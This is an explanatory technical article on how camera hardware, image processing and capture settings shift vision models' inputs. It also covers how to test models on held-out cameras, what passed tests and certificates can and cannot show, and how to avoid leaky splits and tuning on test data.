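# Testing vision models on held-out images from different cameras and acquisition settings

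## How a camera's design and settings change an image

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns information about it, such as a label, boxes around the objects, or a measurement. Developers train the model on example images, each taken by a particular camera at particular settings. A different camera pointed at the same object records different pixel values, and those values are the model's only information about the object. So a model that works on one camera's images may fail on another's. To find out, developers test the model on images from cameras or settings that they kept out of training.

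Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, trained a neural network to estimate the turbidity of water (its cloudiness, in nephelometric turbidity units, NTU) from photographs. They photographed 162 milk suspensions between 0.16 and 50.2 NTU with a Samsung Galaxy A52 on manual settings, using a 3D-printed box with fixed lamps and a high-contrast target under the liquid. The average error on Samsung photographs was 1.208 NTU. They then ran the model, without retraining, on Huawei P60 Pro photographs of 103 samples. Below 10 NTU, the error stayed about the same. Above that, the model underestimated turbidity, and the error grew as the water got cloudier.

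The images a model learns from are its training set. Developers usually set aside a validation set, which they use to choose between versions of the model, and a held-out test set, which plays no part in learning or choosing. Olivares and colleagues used a variant of this for the Samsung figure, splitting the samples into five parts and always scoring the model on a part it had not learned from. The model was therefore tested on new water samples, but with images from the same phone. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026) reports the same weakness in small classifiers with about 30 training images per class. The validation images shared the conditions of the training images, and accuracy on live camera images could be lower. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it gets later is called distribution shift (some papers say "dataset drift" or "covariate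 shift"). A change of camera is one of many causes.

### From the lens to the saved file

Light goes through the lens first. Lenses differ in focal length, which sets how much of the scene fits in the frame, and in how much light they let through. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, estimate that a phone's small aperture collects about a hundredth of the light that a typical DSLR does (a digital single-lens reflex camera, the bulky kind with exchangeable lenses). Lenses also spread light unevenly, so that the corners come out darker than the centre. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) traces part of this to the lens tube, which blocks slanting rays, and part to rays that land on dead areas of the sensor. A DSLR owner can change the lens, the focus and the aperture. A phone owner mostly picks between two or three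 built-in cameras, since most phones have a fixed aperture. (The Huawei in the turbidity experiment looks like an exception: its photographs were predominantly, so apparently not all, at f/2.5.)

The sensor behind the lens is a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge. Each photodiode has a red, green or blue filter over it, and the colours that the filters pass depend on the sensor's make and model. Two different sensors therefore give different readings for the same red jumper, even before any software processing. Sensors also differ in size. Delbracio and colleagues give roughly 5 × 4 mm for a phone sensor and 36 × 24 mm for a full-size DSLR sensor. A small photodiode fills with charge sooner, and a typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness, compared with 4,096 to 16,384 for a DSLR.

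Every sensor is noisy. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists three sources: shot noise, which occurs because photons arrive irregularly, thermal noise in the pixels, and read noise from the circuitry. This noise can affect a model's prediction. In a small demonstration in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice within a couple of seconds, without touching the phone. The two pictures look identical to the eye, but the classifier MobileNetV2 labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". This is a single hand-picked pair, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

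The sensor's readings are the raw data. The image signal processor (ISP), usually a dedicated chip, then turns them into a finished picture. The order varies, but Delbracio and colleagues describe a typical sequence like this:

1. The ISP subtracts the small value that the sensor reports even in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours, and brightens the corners to undo the lens's uneven light. The manufacturer calibrates much of this in the factory.
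2. It fills in the missing colours (demosaicing). Each pixel has measured only one colour of three, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are interpolations.
3. It estimates the colour of the lighting and divides it out, so that white paper looks white. The user can choose a preset for this white balance or leave it on automatic.
4. It converts the sensor's own colours to a standard scale and then adjusts them to taste. DSLR users can pick a style such as "vivid" or "portrait". Manufacturers sometimes sell the same camera with stronger colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.
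5. It squeezes the tones into the 8 to 10 bits of the output, often raising the contrast, and smooths away noise, at some cost in fine detail.
6. It converts the colours for ordinary screens, resizes the picture if need be, and compresses it, usually as a JPEG.

Two manufacturers can buy the same ISP and tune it differently. Many phones also merge a burst of frames into each photograph; HDR+, a method in Google's phones, merges between two and eight. Some phones can save a raw file, but Cidon and colleagues warn that phone vendors typically give no access to the data before it reaches the ISP chip, so a phone's "raw" photograph may already have gone through some of these stages.

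Even compression, the last step, can change a model's answer. When Cidon and colleagues saved the same photographs at three JPEG qualities, accuracy was nearly the same at each (54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%), but 7.6% of the photographs got a correct label at one quality and a wrong one at another.

### ISO, exposure time and aperture

Three settings decide how bright a photograph comes out. Exposure time, or shutter speed, is how long the sensor collects light. Aperture is the width of the lens opening, which photographers write as an f-number: the focal length divided by the diameter of the opening, so that a bigger number means a smaller hole. ISO is the gain, the factor by which the camera amplifies the signal. With exposure time *t*, f-number *N* and ISO *S*, and the scene and lighting held constant,

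$$\text{brightness} \propto \frac{t \cdot S}{N^2}.$$

Photographers count changes in exposure in stops, and one stop is a factor of two. Lengthening the shutter time from 1/60 s to 1/30 s adds one stop, as does raising the ISO from 400 to 800. Narrowing the aperture from f/8 to f/16 halves its diameter, which quarters its area and removes two stops.

Each setting also has a side effect. A longer exposure blurs whatever moves. A wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus from front to back (a shallower depth of field). A higher ISO amplifies the noise along with the signal. Here are three triplets that give equally bright photographs of the same scene, up to the rounding in the camera's scale of shutter speeds:

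| Aperture | Exposure time | ISO | Stops gained and lost against the first row | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f/8 | 1/60 s | 400 | none | none |
| f/16 | 1/15 s | 400 | −2 aperture, +2 time | more in focus, more motion blur |
| f/8 | 1/250 s | 1600 | −2 time, +2 gain | less motion blur, more noise |

In the first two rows, each patch of the sensor receives the same amount of light. In the third, it receives only a quarter as much, and amplification makes up the rest. Random photon counts scatter by about the square root of their average, so a quarter of the light halves the ratio of signal to shot noise, and no gain setting can restore it.

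Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, tested whether such differences matter to a model. They photographed still objects with a Canon DSLR over a grid of camera settings in one-stop steps and grouped the pictures of each scene by exposure. (They label the groups by "EV offset", the number of stops away from the best exposure; −1 means half the light needed.) The pictures within a group look nearly the same, but the five best classifiers were still inconsistent on nearly 10% of the groups, and some others on more than 20%. The measure counts a group as inconsistent only when the spread of the scores exceeds their average. For right-or-wrong scores, this means the model is right on some of the pictures but fewer than half, so milder disagreements aren't counted.

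For most photographs, the camera's auto exposure sets the exposure time, the ISO and, where it can, the aperture. Among photographs in common training datasets that still carried information about their settings, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that 50 to 80% were taken on automatic settings, and inferred that most are well exposed. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, point out that auto exposure is designed to make images look good to people, which may not suit a model.

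The two phones in the turbidity experiment differed in several settings at once. The Samsung stayed at f/1.8, 1/60 s and ISO 50, while the Huawei mostly used f/2.5 and 1/100 s, at ISO 50 or 100. By the formula, the Huawei's smaller aperture reduced the light by about 0.9 of a stop and its shorter exposure by about 0.7, so each patch of its sensor got less than a third as much light as the Samsung's. At ISO 100, the higher gain made up one stop of the difference in image brightness. The Huawei was also on automatic exposure. Cloudier milk changes how much light comes back to the lens, so a camera that corrects for brightness could remove part of the signal the model relied on. The recorded settings aren't enough to tell whether that happened here.

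### The finished image as v = P(x)

A little notation helps to keep the causes apart. Following Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, call the raw data *x*, the processing *P* and the finished image *v*:

$$v = P(x).$$

Suppose a grey patch gives raw red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.8, 0.4). One camera's white balance estimates the light as (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) and divides the raw values by this estimate to get (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), a neutral grey. Another camera's white balance estimates the light as (0.5, 1.0, 0.4) and gets (0.8, 0.8, 1.0), which is bluish, even though the patch, the lighting and the raw data are the same. Let *P* and *P′* be the first and second cameras' processing, and let *x* be the raw data. If a model is trained on images *P(x)* and then given images *P′(x)*, there is a distribution shift,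 although the scenes and their correct labels have not changed.

Cidon and colleagues took raw photographs from an iPhone and a Samsung and converted each one with ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins for two image signal processors (ISPs). The classifier was right on 54.75% of the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% of the Photoshop versions. Accuracy differed by only about five points, but the classifier labeled just one of the two versions correctly for 14.11% of the photographs. If the figures all cover the same photographs, about 9.5% were labeled correctly only in the ImageMagick version and about 4.7% only in the Photoshop version.

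Changing the lens, sensor, exposure time, aperture, ISO or lighting alters *x* itself, before the ISP processes it. Oala and colleagues state that their framework covers changes in the ISP but not in the lens or sensor. A software update may change only *P*, while a new phone changes both *P* and *x*, so the model receives *P′(x′)*. A new ISO or exposure time can also change the processing, because many ISPs use these settings to determine how strongly to reduce noise.

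*Deepfakes* (2025) contains a case where processing seems to matter more than the brand of phone. Programs that detect computer-generated images did fine on 1,000 iPhone photographs from a web collection, which were mostly small and compressed, but most lost much of their accuracy on a few dozen raw photographs from an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. This is only suggestive, because the two sets surely also differ in subject matter and phone model.

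### Catalogue testing and augmentation testing

Catalogue testing, a term from Oala and colleagues, means testing a model on datasets of real images taken with other cameras or settings and kept out of training. The held-out part can be a whole device, like the Huawei phone, or just a range of settings. For example, Baek and colleagues photographed the validation part of their dataset at ISO 200, 800, 3200 and 12800, and the test part at 250, 2000 and 16000. Each image came through a real lens, sensor and ISP, so there is no need to argue that a camera could have produced it. However, collecting the images takes work, and their capture settings can't be adjusted afterwards to create a slightly different test.

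Augmentation testing means altering finished images in software, for example by adding noise or blur, and testing the model on the results. It is fast, cheap and adjustable, but it makes the change after the camera's processing is done. A real sensor's noise enters in the raw data *x*. Demosaicing then mixes it between neighbouring pixels, smoothing removes some of it, and the tone curve stretches what is left in some parts of the picture and squeezes it in others. Noise that a tester adds to the finished image *v* has gone through none of these steps, so the altered image may be one that no camera would produce (in the terms of Oala and colleagues, it may not be physically faithful). A middle way is to keep the raw data and vary the processing *P* in software, as they did with twelve pipelines.

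### Early work

In *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) published 4,652 images of office objects in 31 categories, a collection now known as Office-31. The images came from online shops, a DSLR and a cheap webcam. The DSLR and webcam recorded the same objects, five per category, so Saenko and colleagues attributed the difference between those two sets mostly to the cameras. A simple classifier trained on webcam images was right 34% of the time on other webcam images and 14% on DSLR images. When trained on DSLR images, it was right 31% of the time on other DSLR images and 25% on webcam images. Accuracy fell from 33% to 3% between shop and webcam images when the classifier was trained on shop images, but the lighting, backgrounds and viewpoints also changed. The tests used greyscale images, so differences in colour did not affect the results.

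In *On Sensor Bias in Experimental Methods* (2012, sometimes cited as 2011), Andreopoulos and Tsotsos varied shutter speed and gain under changing illumination and found that popular vision algorithms differed significantly in how sensitive they were to these changes. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) describes the dependence as very strong and so orderly that it seemed to follow a physical law. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, the evidence came from only four scenes.

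Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to tell which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. They also trained car-recognition models on one dataset and tested them on others. Average precision, a score that rewards ranking the true cars first, fell from 53.4% on images from the same dataset to 27.5% on images from the others. They named four likely causes, including "capture bias", by which they meant photographers' habits. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, came from the cameras. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) explicitly included the device in capture bias.

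The camera still matters even with much larger models and datasets. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) tested modern image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for comparison. Each encoder was given a photograph of an object and had to find a picture of the same object taken with another type of camera. The encoders did much worse when the incorrect options came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

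## What a passed test shows and what it does not guarantee

### Writing the claim down

"The turbidity model works on other phones" is too vague to test. There is no list of phones in it, no lighting, and no size of error that would count as failing. Before taking any pictures, a tester should write down the task, the devices, the conditions and the tolerable loss of accuracy. For the milk suspensions of Olivares and colleagues, a testable version could be:

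> For milk suspensions between 0.16 and 50.2 NTU, photographed in the printed box under its own lamps with a Huawei P60 Pro on automatic exposure, the model's average error is at most 1.5 NTU both below and above 10 NTU.

The limit of 1.5 NTU is only an example, about 0.3 NTU above the model's error on Samsung photographs. The people who rely on the readings have to choose the limit before they see the result.

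The words "both below 10 NTU and above it" matter because the model performed well on Huawei images of clear water but not of cloudy water. Suppose the average error is 1 NTU on clear samples and 4 NTU on cloudy ones. With 90 clear samples and 10 cloudy ones, the overall average is 1.3 NTU and the model passes, but with 50 of each, the average is 2.5 NTU and it fails.

Oala and colleagues point out that the rules for medical software, autonomous vehicles and some other products require a clear statement of the product's limits of use. They imagine one party training a model and licensing it to another, who needs to know which image settings the model shouldn't be used with.

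### Which images a camera can produce

Oala and colleagues give an exact definition of a physically faithful image. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the raw data that could arise in the situation of interest, and let *P′* be the new camera's processing. The finished images that this camera could produce form the set

$$P'[\mathcal{X}] = \{P'(x) : x \in \mathcal{X}\}.$$

An image is physically faithful with respect to a shift to *P′* if it lies in this set. Faithfulness therefore depends on the processing chain, and an image that one camera could produce may be impossible for another.

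A captured photograph always meets the definition, because the file is *P′(x)* for whatever *x* the sensor recorded. Manufacturers rarely publish what *P′* does, but the tester doesn't need to know.

Adding noise to a finished image can result in an image that the ISP could not have produced from any raw data. For example, a sensor might measure green at only the outer two of three neighbouring pixels, with readings of 0.40 and 0.60. A simple ISP fills in the middle value with their average, giving (0.40, 0.50, 0.60). If a tester then adds noise of −0.02, +0.05 and +0.01, the row becomes (0.38, 0.55, 0.61). This ISP could not have produced that row, because it would have averaged 0.38 and 0.61 to get a middle value of 0.495.

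Real demosaicing is more sophisticated than averaging, but a counting argument still applies. A sensor with *N* pixels and 1,024 brightness levels can produce at most $2^{10N}$ different raw readings, while there are $2^{24N}$ possible colour images with *N* pixels and 8 bits per colour. Any fixed method of processing a single frame can therefore produce at most one in $2^{14N}$ of those images, and an image with noise drawn separately for every colour value is very unlikely to be one of them.

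The counting argument fails if someone shrinks the image afterwards. With a quarter of the pixels, only $2^{6N}$ images are possible, fewer than the number of possible raw readings, so counting no longer rules any image out. Oala and colleagues are suitably careful, writing only that a noisy image might not belong to the set for any processing chain.

Exact membership matters because closeness in pixel values is a poor guide to how a model will react. The impossible row above is very close to a possible one, and a model might treat the two alike, but their closeness doesn't establish that it will. Oala and colleagues varied the processing of microscope images for a model that classifies white blood cells. In one comparison, changing the blur settings moved the images almost twice as far, in total pixel difference, as changing the black level (the small value that the ISP subtracts for darkness),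 yet the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. A failure on an unfaithful image therefore counts against the model only with a further argument that the model would also fail on some image that a camera can take.

Faithful doesn't mean likely, either. A photograph taken with a thumb over the lens is perfectly faithful.

### Why a failure tells more than a pass

Suppose for a moment that the claim is absolute, and that the model is supposed to be right on every image from the listed cameras under the listed conditions. A failure then counts against it by a short argument:

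1. The claim covers every image that the listed cameras can produce under the listed conditions.
2. The test image is one of these, because a listed camera took it under those conditions.
3. The reference answer for the image is correct.
4. The model's answer is wrong.

It follows that the model is wrong on at least one image that the claim covers, and the claim is false. It doesn't matter whether the tester took ten pictures or ten thousand. (Premises 2 and 3 can of course fail in practice. Someone mislabels a sample, or forgets to switch on a lamp.)

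A model that is right on every test image may still be wrong on other images the claim covers. To rule this out, the tester must also show either that the test images include every covered image, or that the model's answers on the rest follow from its answers on the test images. Capturing the images shows neither, because it only ensures that each individual test case is possible.

Most claims have a tolerance in them, and this blurs the asymmetry. If the claim is 95% accuracy on one particular phone, a single wrong answer refutes nothing. A score of 80% on a large and fair sample is good evidence against the claim and 97% is good evidence for it, so for that one phone the two results tell about equally much. The asymmetry comes back when the claim covers many phones. If every phone has to stay above 95%, then one phone that is clearly at 80% sinks the claim, whereas five phones at 97% leave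 the sixth open. (How much the five can reveal about the sixth is a statistical question, and depends on how the tester picked them.)

### What a pass leaves open

A passed test doesn't cover cameras the tester left out, or untested settings on the cameras the tester used. Baek and colleagues, for example, took no test photographs between ISO 2000 and ISO 16000, which are three stops apart. A model that does well at both settings probably does well at ISO 8000 too, but the ISP may switch to stronger noise reduction somewhere between them. To rule out a drop in accuracy there, the tester would need a limit on how quickly accuracy can change with ISO, which a test on captured photographs doesn't provide.

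Combinations of settings are harder to cover than single settings. Five phones, eight ISO values, eight exposure times, four white-balance presets and three JPEG qualities give 3,840 combinations. A tester who starts from a default and changes one setting at a time covers 20 per phone, or 100 in all, under 3% of the total. A model could pass at high ISO and under the "tungsten" preset but fail when a user has both.

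Then there is the worst case. An average over captured images is a poor way of finding it, since nobody chose those images to be difficult for this particular model. Oala and colleagues searched for it directly. They built an ISP in software whose settings a computer can adjust by gradient descent, the same method that trains neural networks, and had it minimise

$$\lambda \lVert V - \tilde V \rVert^2 - \mathcal{L}(\tilde V, Y),$$

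where *V* stands for the normal finished images, *Ṽ* for the same raw data under altered processing, *Y* for the correct answers and $\mathcal{L}$ for the model's error. The first term penalises visible changes, and the second rewards mistakes. A smaller λ gives the search more room. The search alters the processing for all the images together and never retouches a single picture, so the results stay faithful to an ISP that someone could build.

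When the search could vary the processing settings widely enough, it found settings that made the blood-cell classifier considerably less accurate. Among the individual steps, changes to black level and denoising reduced accuracy the most. The performance of a second model, which marks cars in drone images, fell less.

Searching for harmful processing settings with gradient descent is a stricter test of processing than trying a handful of cameras. But it needs raw data, and it leaves out the lens and the sensor. Gradient descent can miss the worst setting, so a harmful setting may exist even if the search finds none. A harmful setting that it does find may not match any camera on sale.

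Finally, a failed test doesn't show why the model failed. Oala and colleagues note that without an explicit model of the image processing, there is little hope of separating the reasons for a drop in performance. The Huawei photographs are enough to reject the claim about cloudy water, but not to determine which of the differences between the two phones caused the failure.

### Prints, resized files and firmware updates

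The definition looks clean until someone applies it to the files that testers actually have.

Suppose a tester photographs a printed picture of a water bottle with the listed phone, which records and processes the raw data as usual. The file is certainly faithful to the phone's processing, but whether it belongs in the test depends on $\mathcal{X}$. If the claim is about reading printed labels, it belongs, because prints are exactly what the phone will photograph. If the claim is about real bottles, $\mathcal{X}$ contains the raw data that real bottles produce, and a flat print with a narrower range of brightness may produce readings that no bottle would. The tester then has to show separately that models treat photographs of prints and photographs of real bottles alike.

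Sometimes somebody has shrunk a captured file and saved it again as a JPEG. If *R* is this extra step, the file is *R(P′(x))*, which is faithful to the chain "camera, then *R*" but perhaps not to the camera alone. Many vision systems shrink their input anyway, and if the deployed system uses the same *R*, then *R* is part of the chain under test. If a photo-sharing website applied *R* and the deployed system takes its images straight from the camera, the tester is partly testing augmentation without noticing. The difference matters because JPEG quality alone can change a classifier's answer, as Cidon and colleagues found.

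The third case is a phone whose firmware has changed since the tester used it. The old processing *P′* produced its old photographs, and the new processing *P″* may be unable to produce them. A failure on them still counts for users who haven't installed the update, but for everyone else it's only a warning. The tester can address this by stating the firmware version in the claim, along with the phone model. A tester who kept the raw data can also run them through the new processing, if the manufacturer makes it available outside the phone. A tester who kept only the JPEGs can't do this exactly because, as Oala and colleagues explain, the ISP discards information, and methods for recovering raw data from finished images are only approximate.

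### Certificates over a range of camera movements

A certificate is a proof that covers every image in a range, which a set of captured images cannot do. The tester specifies a transformation, such as "the camera turns by up to 1°", and software tries to prove that the model's answer stays the same for every turn in that range.

Blurring, rotating and shifting were among the earlier transformations that certification methods targeted, and even these are hard to certify. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that interpolation and rounding prevent image transformations from adding up exactly, so turning a picture by 10° and then by 5° gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 15° at once. *GSmooth* (2022) reports certified accuracy of 67.4% under Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny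 photographs, against 63.6% for the earlier *TSS* (2020). Other types of blur, and pixelation, were harder to certify than Gaussian blur.

Camera movement is closer to the subject of testing across cameras. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, set out to prove that

$$g(x) = g(\phi(x, \alpha)) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in S,$$

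where *x* is now the finished image at the original camera position, *φ(x, α)* is the image after a movement *α*, and *S* is a range of movements along or around a single axis. What this proves is that the label stays the same. The label is correct throughout the range only if it was correct to begin with.

The method also shows how closely settings must be sampled to account for those in between. Hu and colleagues start from a dense 3D model of the scene, made of coloured points. As the virtual camera moves, each pixel keeps showing the same point until another replaces it. If the steps between sampled positions are shorter than the shortest distance over which any pixel keeps showing the same point, then at any position in between, every pixel has the value it had at either the sample before or the sample after.

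They then replace the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to the image many times over and averages the scores. Small changes in the image can only shift such an average by so much. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is a lower limit on the winning label's average score and *p*<sub>B</sub> an upper limit on the runner-up's, the label can't change as long as every pair of neighbouring sampled images *v*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>i+1</sub> satisfies

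$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum (v_i - v_{i+1})^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

with the sum over all pixels and colours, σ the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. (The right-hand side uses the least favourable scores among the sampled positions.) With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.64. In a colour image of 32 × 56 pixels, every value could then change by about 3 levels out of 255 from one step to the next.

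A computer can only estimate these average scores from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper, calls this insufficient where safety is critical and proposes a deterministic version that uses linear programming to bound the pixel values.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do without the 3D model by assuming that the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway. A movement of the camera then shifts the image points according to a single matrix,

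$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K_0^{-1},$$

where *R* and *t* are the camera's rotation and shift, *n* and *d* give the direction and distance of the flat surface, and *K*<sub>0</sub> and *K* describe the focal length and image centre before and after. They further assume a pinhole camera, a known lens distortion, and no objects that get in the way as the viewpoint changes. They also set *K* = *K*<sub>0</sub>, which means that the same camera takes both images. The formula would leave room for a second focal length, but not for a second sensor's colours and noise or a second ISP. So these certificates cover a camera that moves and not a camera that someone replaces.

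Durand and colleagues cover the angles in between with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.40 at 0° and 0.46 at 1°, and can't change by more than 0.1 per degree. Then it can't exceed 0.48 anywhere in between, because from a higher peak it couldn't fall back to 0.46 by 1°. Here the limit comes from the geometry of the camera, whereas the ISO case had no such limit.

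This step produces bounds that contain every image the moving camera could produce, along with some it couldn't. Captured test images are all possible, but they cover only some of the possible images. A certificate is therefore conclusive under the assumptions, while a failure to certify may come from an image that no camera position would give. Artificial borders are one cause of such failures. When the camera turns, new scenery should enter the frame, but the method has only one photograph and fills the gap with black. On CIFAR-10, with turns of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images with black borders and 42% when they filled the gap with mirrored image content.

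### What certification could do by 2026

Durand and colleagues tried their method on a classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. They certified no images for networks that recognise traffic signs, although 178 of those runs hit a limit without an answer. A network that reads handwritten digits did better, but the certified share fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1° to 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. The remaining images lacked a proof, but the networks may still classify them correctly.

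Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reporting on the annual competition for verification software in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Their camera-movement benchmark has images of 32 × 56 pixels, networks with four or six layers, and movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used movements of the same size. Computing time is another obstacle. On networks that developers had trained to be certifiable, one of the leading programs failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 proofs within 1,000 seconds per proof, and for one network it failed to finish 14.33%.

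Each of these certificates also covers only a range of changes to one particular photograph, not new photographs. One of the competition's networks, trained on German traffic signs, correctly classified 96.45% of German test images, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones. The signs and streets differ in Belgium and China, and presumably the cameras do too. A certificate for small changes to a German photograph wouldn't have revealed this drop in accuracy, but running the network on the foreign images did.

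*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, may come closest to certifying a model across devices. Its blur calculation takes the target's horizontal and vertical offset, its brightness, and a blur parameter that depends on how the device was manufactured. A proof over a range of values for the blur parameter would cover differences in blur between individual devices. But the manufacturer's blur formula contains operations that are difficult for verification software, so the team trained a small neural network to imitate the formula and ran the verification on that network. They judge the network's error negligible compared with the sensor's noise, and the proof applies to the real device only if that judgment is correct.

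## Choosing which cameras to hold out

### Listing the devices and the conditions of use

To choose test cameras from the devices and conditions named in the written claim, the tester needs a list detailed enough to show which entries are alike. A laboratory with a single slide scanner has only one device to list, but a phone app may run on hundreds, which the developer has to identify from sales figures, server logs or customers' purchasing departments. For each device, the tester also records anything that could change the image: which lens the app uses, the resolution, the firmware version, which automatic functions are on, the distance to the object and the lighting.

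Even cheap cameras of the same type can differ considerably. *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference* (Brown, Nguyen and Raj, 2024) compared six webcams with fields of view from 55° to 90°. In a simple pinhole model, a mug at a given distance fills about half as much of the picture's width at 90° as at 55°. Four of the webcams focused automatically and two had a fixed focus. Brown and colleagues photographed five drinking vessels and gave the pictures to a classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier's top answer could change with the webcam, even between webcams with similar fields of view, mostly when the background was busier. Five vessels are too few to estimate how often this happens. Some manufacturers didn't publish the sensor size or the aperture, so a tester's list of camera specifications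 will have gaps too.

The tester then has to decide how much a test camera should differ from the training cameras. Two phones of the same model differ only by manufacturing tolerances, while a new hospital brings new staff and new patients along with its scanner. A sensible rule is to hold out whatever will be new when the model goes into use, and to hold it out whole:

| New in use | What the tester holds out | What the training images may still share with it |
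|---|---|---|
| Another unit of a known camera model | One unit, by serial number | Lens design, sensor type, ISP |
| A new camera model | All units of that model | The maker's ISP tuning |
| A new maker | All of that maker's models | A sensor from the same supplier |
| A new hospital or other site | Everything recorded at that site | The scanner model |

Within each row, the tester also chooses how to select the held-out cameras. Drawing them at random from the list shows how the model does on a typical new camera. Picking the oddest-looking camera makes the test harder, but the score is then a poor guide to performance on a typical one. Both methods are legitimate, but readers of the score need to know which was used.

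### A random split that hides the failure

People usually make a test set by shuffling all the images and setting a fifth aside. Suppose a fruit grower wants a model that tells bruised apples from sound ones. One worker takes 1,000 photographs with phone A next to the reject bin, and 900 of them show bruised apples. Another takes 1,000 with phone B at the packing table, and 100 of them show bruised apples. Phone A gives its photographs a slight yellow cast. The model learns only one rule, that yellowish pictures show bruised apples.

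The developer shuffles the 2,000 photographs and keeps 400 for testing, 200 from each phone. The model labels every apple from phone A bruised and every apple from phone B sound, and is right on 180 from each. That 90% accuracy looks good enough for a product. The developer then tests the model on 500 photographs from phone C, half of them of bruised apples. These photographs lack the yellow cast that the model treats as a sign of bruising, so it labels every apple sound and is right on 250, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

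Adding phone C to the shuffle doesn't help much. A fifth of 2,500 photographs is 500, of which about 100 come from phone C. With the same rule, the model gets 360 of the 400 easier photographs right and 50 of the 100 from phone C. Its overall accuracy is 82%, which obscures the 50% accuracy on phone C. A real model would probably also learn something about phone C from the 400 phone C photographs in training, an advantage it won't have with a customer's phone.

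Random splits also put near-duplicate images in both the training and test sets. Camera traps, which ecologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals, shoot in short bursts, and two frames from one burst can be almost identical. A model that has memorised the first frame can label the second correctly without having learned to recognise the animal. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets split by real differences, such as which hospital the data came from, and in the camera-trap dataset they kept all the frames from each burst on the same side of the split.

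Holding out cameras or sites requires recording which one each image came from and splitting the data on that column. This is fairly easy, but researchers often haven't done it. For example, the original Camelyon17 competition, on finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, had slides from the same five hospitals in both its training and test data.

### Tuning needs cameras of its own

Developers usually train several models, with different learning rates, training times and architectures, and keep the one that does best on the validation images. If those images come from the test camera, they are choosing the model for its performance on that camera, and the test no longer fairly measures performance on a new one.

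One is luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each of which would in the long run be right on 70% of photographs from the new phone. The developer scores each version on 200 photographs. Chance alone scatters such scores by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If the scatter is independent between versions, the best of 20 lies on average about 1.87 of these standard deviations above the truth. The developer reports 76% for a model whose real accuracy is 70%. (Versions that make mostly the same mistakes scatter less independently, and then the exaggeration is smaller.)

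More photographs would shrink this error but not the other one. The winning version may really be better on the test phone, perhaps because it handles that phone's white balance well, but no better than the other versions on any other phone. The score is then accurate for a phone that the developer has in effect used for training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, complain that researchers who publish methods for coping with new kinds of data often don't say how they tuned them, and that tuning on the test data is unsound. They argue that a training method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Translated to cameras, they compare these rules:

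1. The developer sets aside some images from each training camera and tunes on those. This assumes that images from the new camera will be similar.
2. The developer leaves out each training camera in turn, trains on the others, and scores the result on the camera left out. The settings with the best average win, and the developer uses them to train once more on all the training cameras. This assumes that the new camera comes from the same broad population as the training cameras.
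3. The developer tunes on images from the test camera. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark. They ask anyone who does it to label the results as such and to limit access to the test data. In their own runs, they allowed 20 looks per method.

They tried all three rules on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks in total. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 67.0% under the first rule, 63.8% under the second and 68.9% under the third. Tuning on the test data therefore raised accuracy by about two points on average, but the gain varied widely. It was 5.5 points (from 47.2% to 52.7%) on Terra Incognita, their only collection of camera-trap pictures, and zero on a collection of everyday objects. The second rule's low average comes mostly from one artificial set of coloured digits. On Terra Incognita, its accuracy was only one point lower than under the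 first rule.

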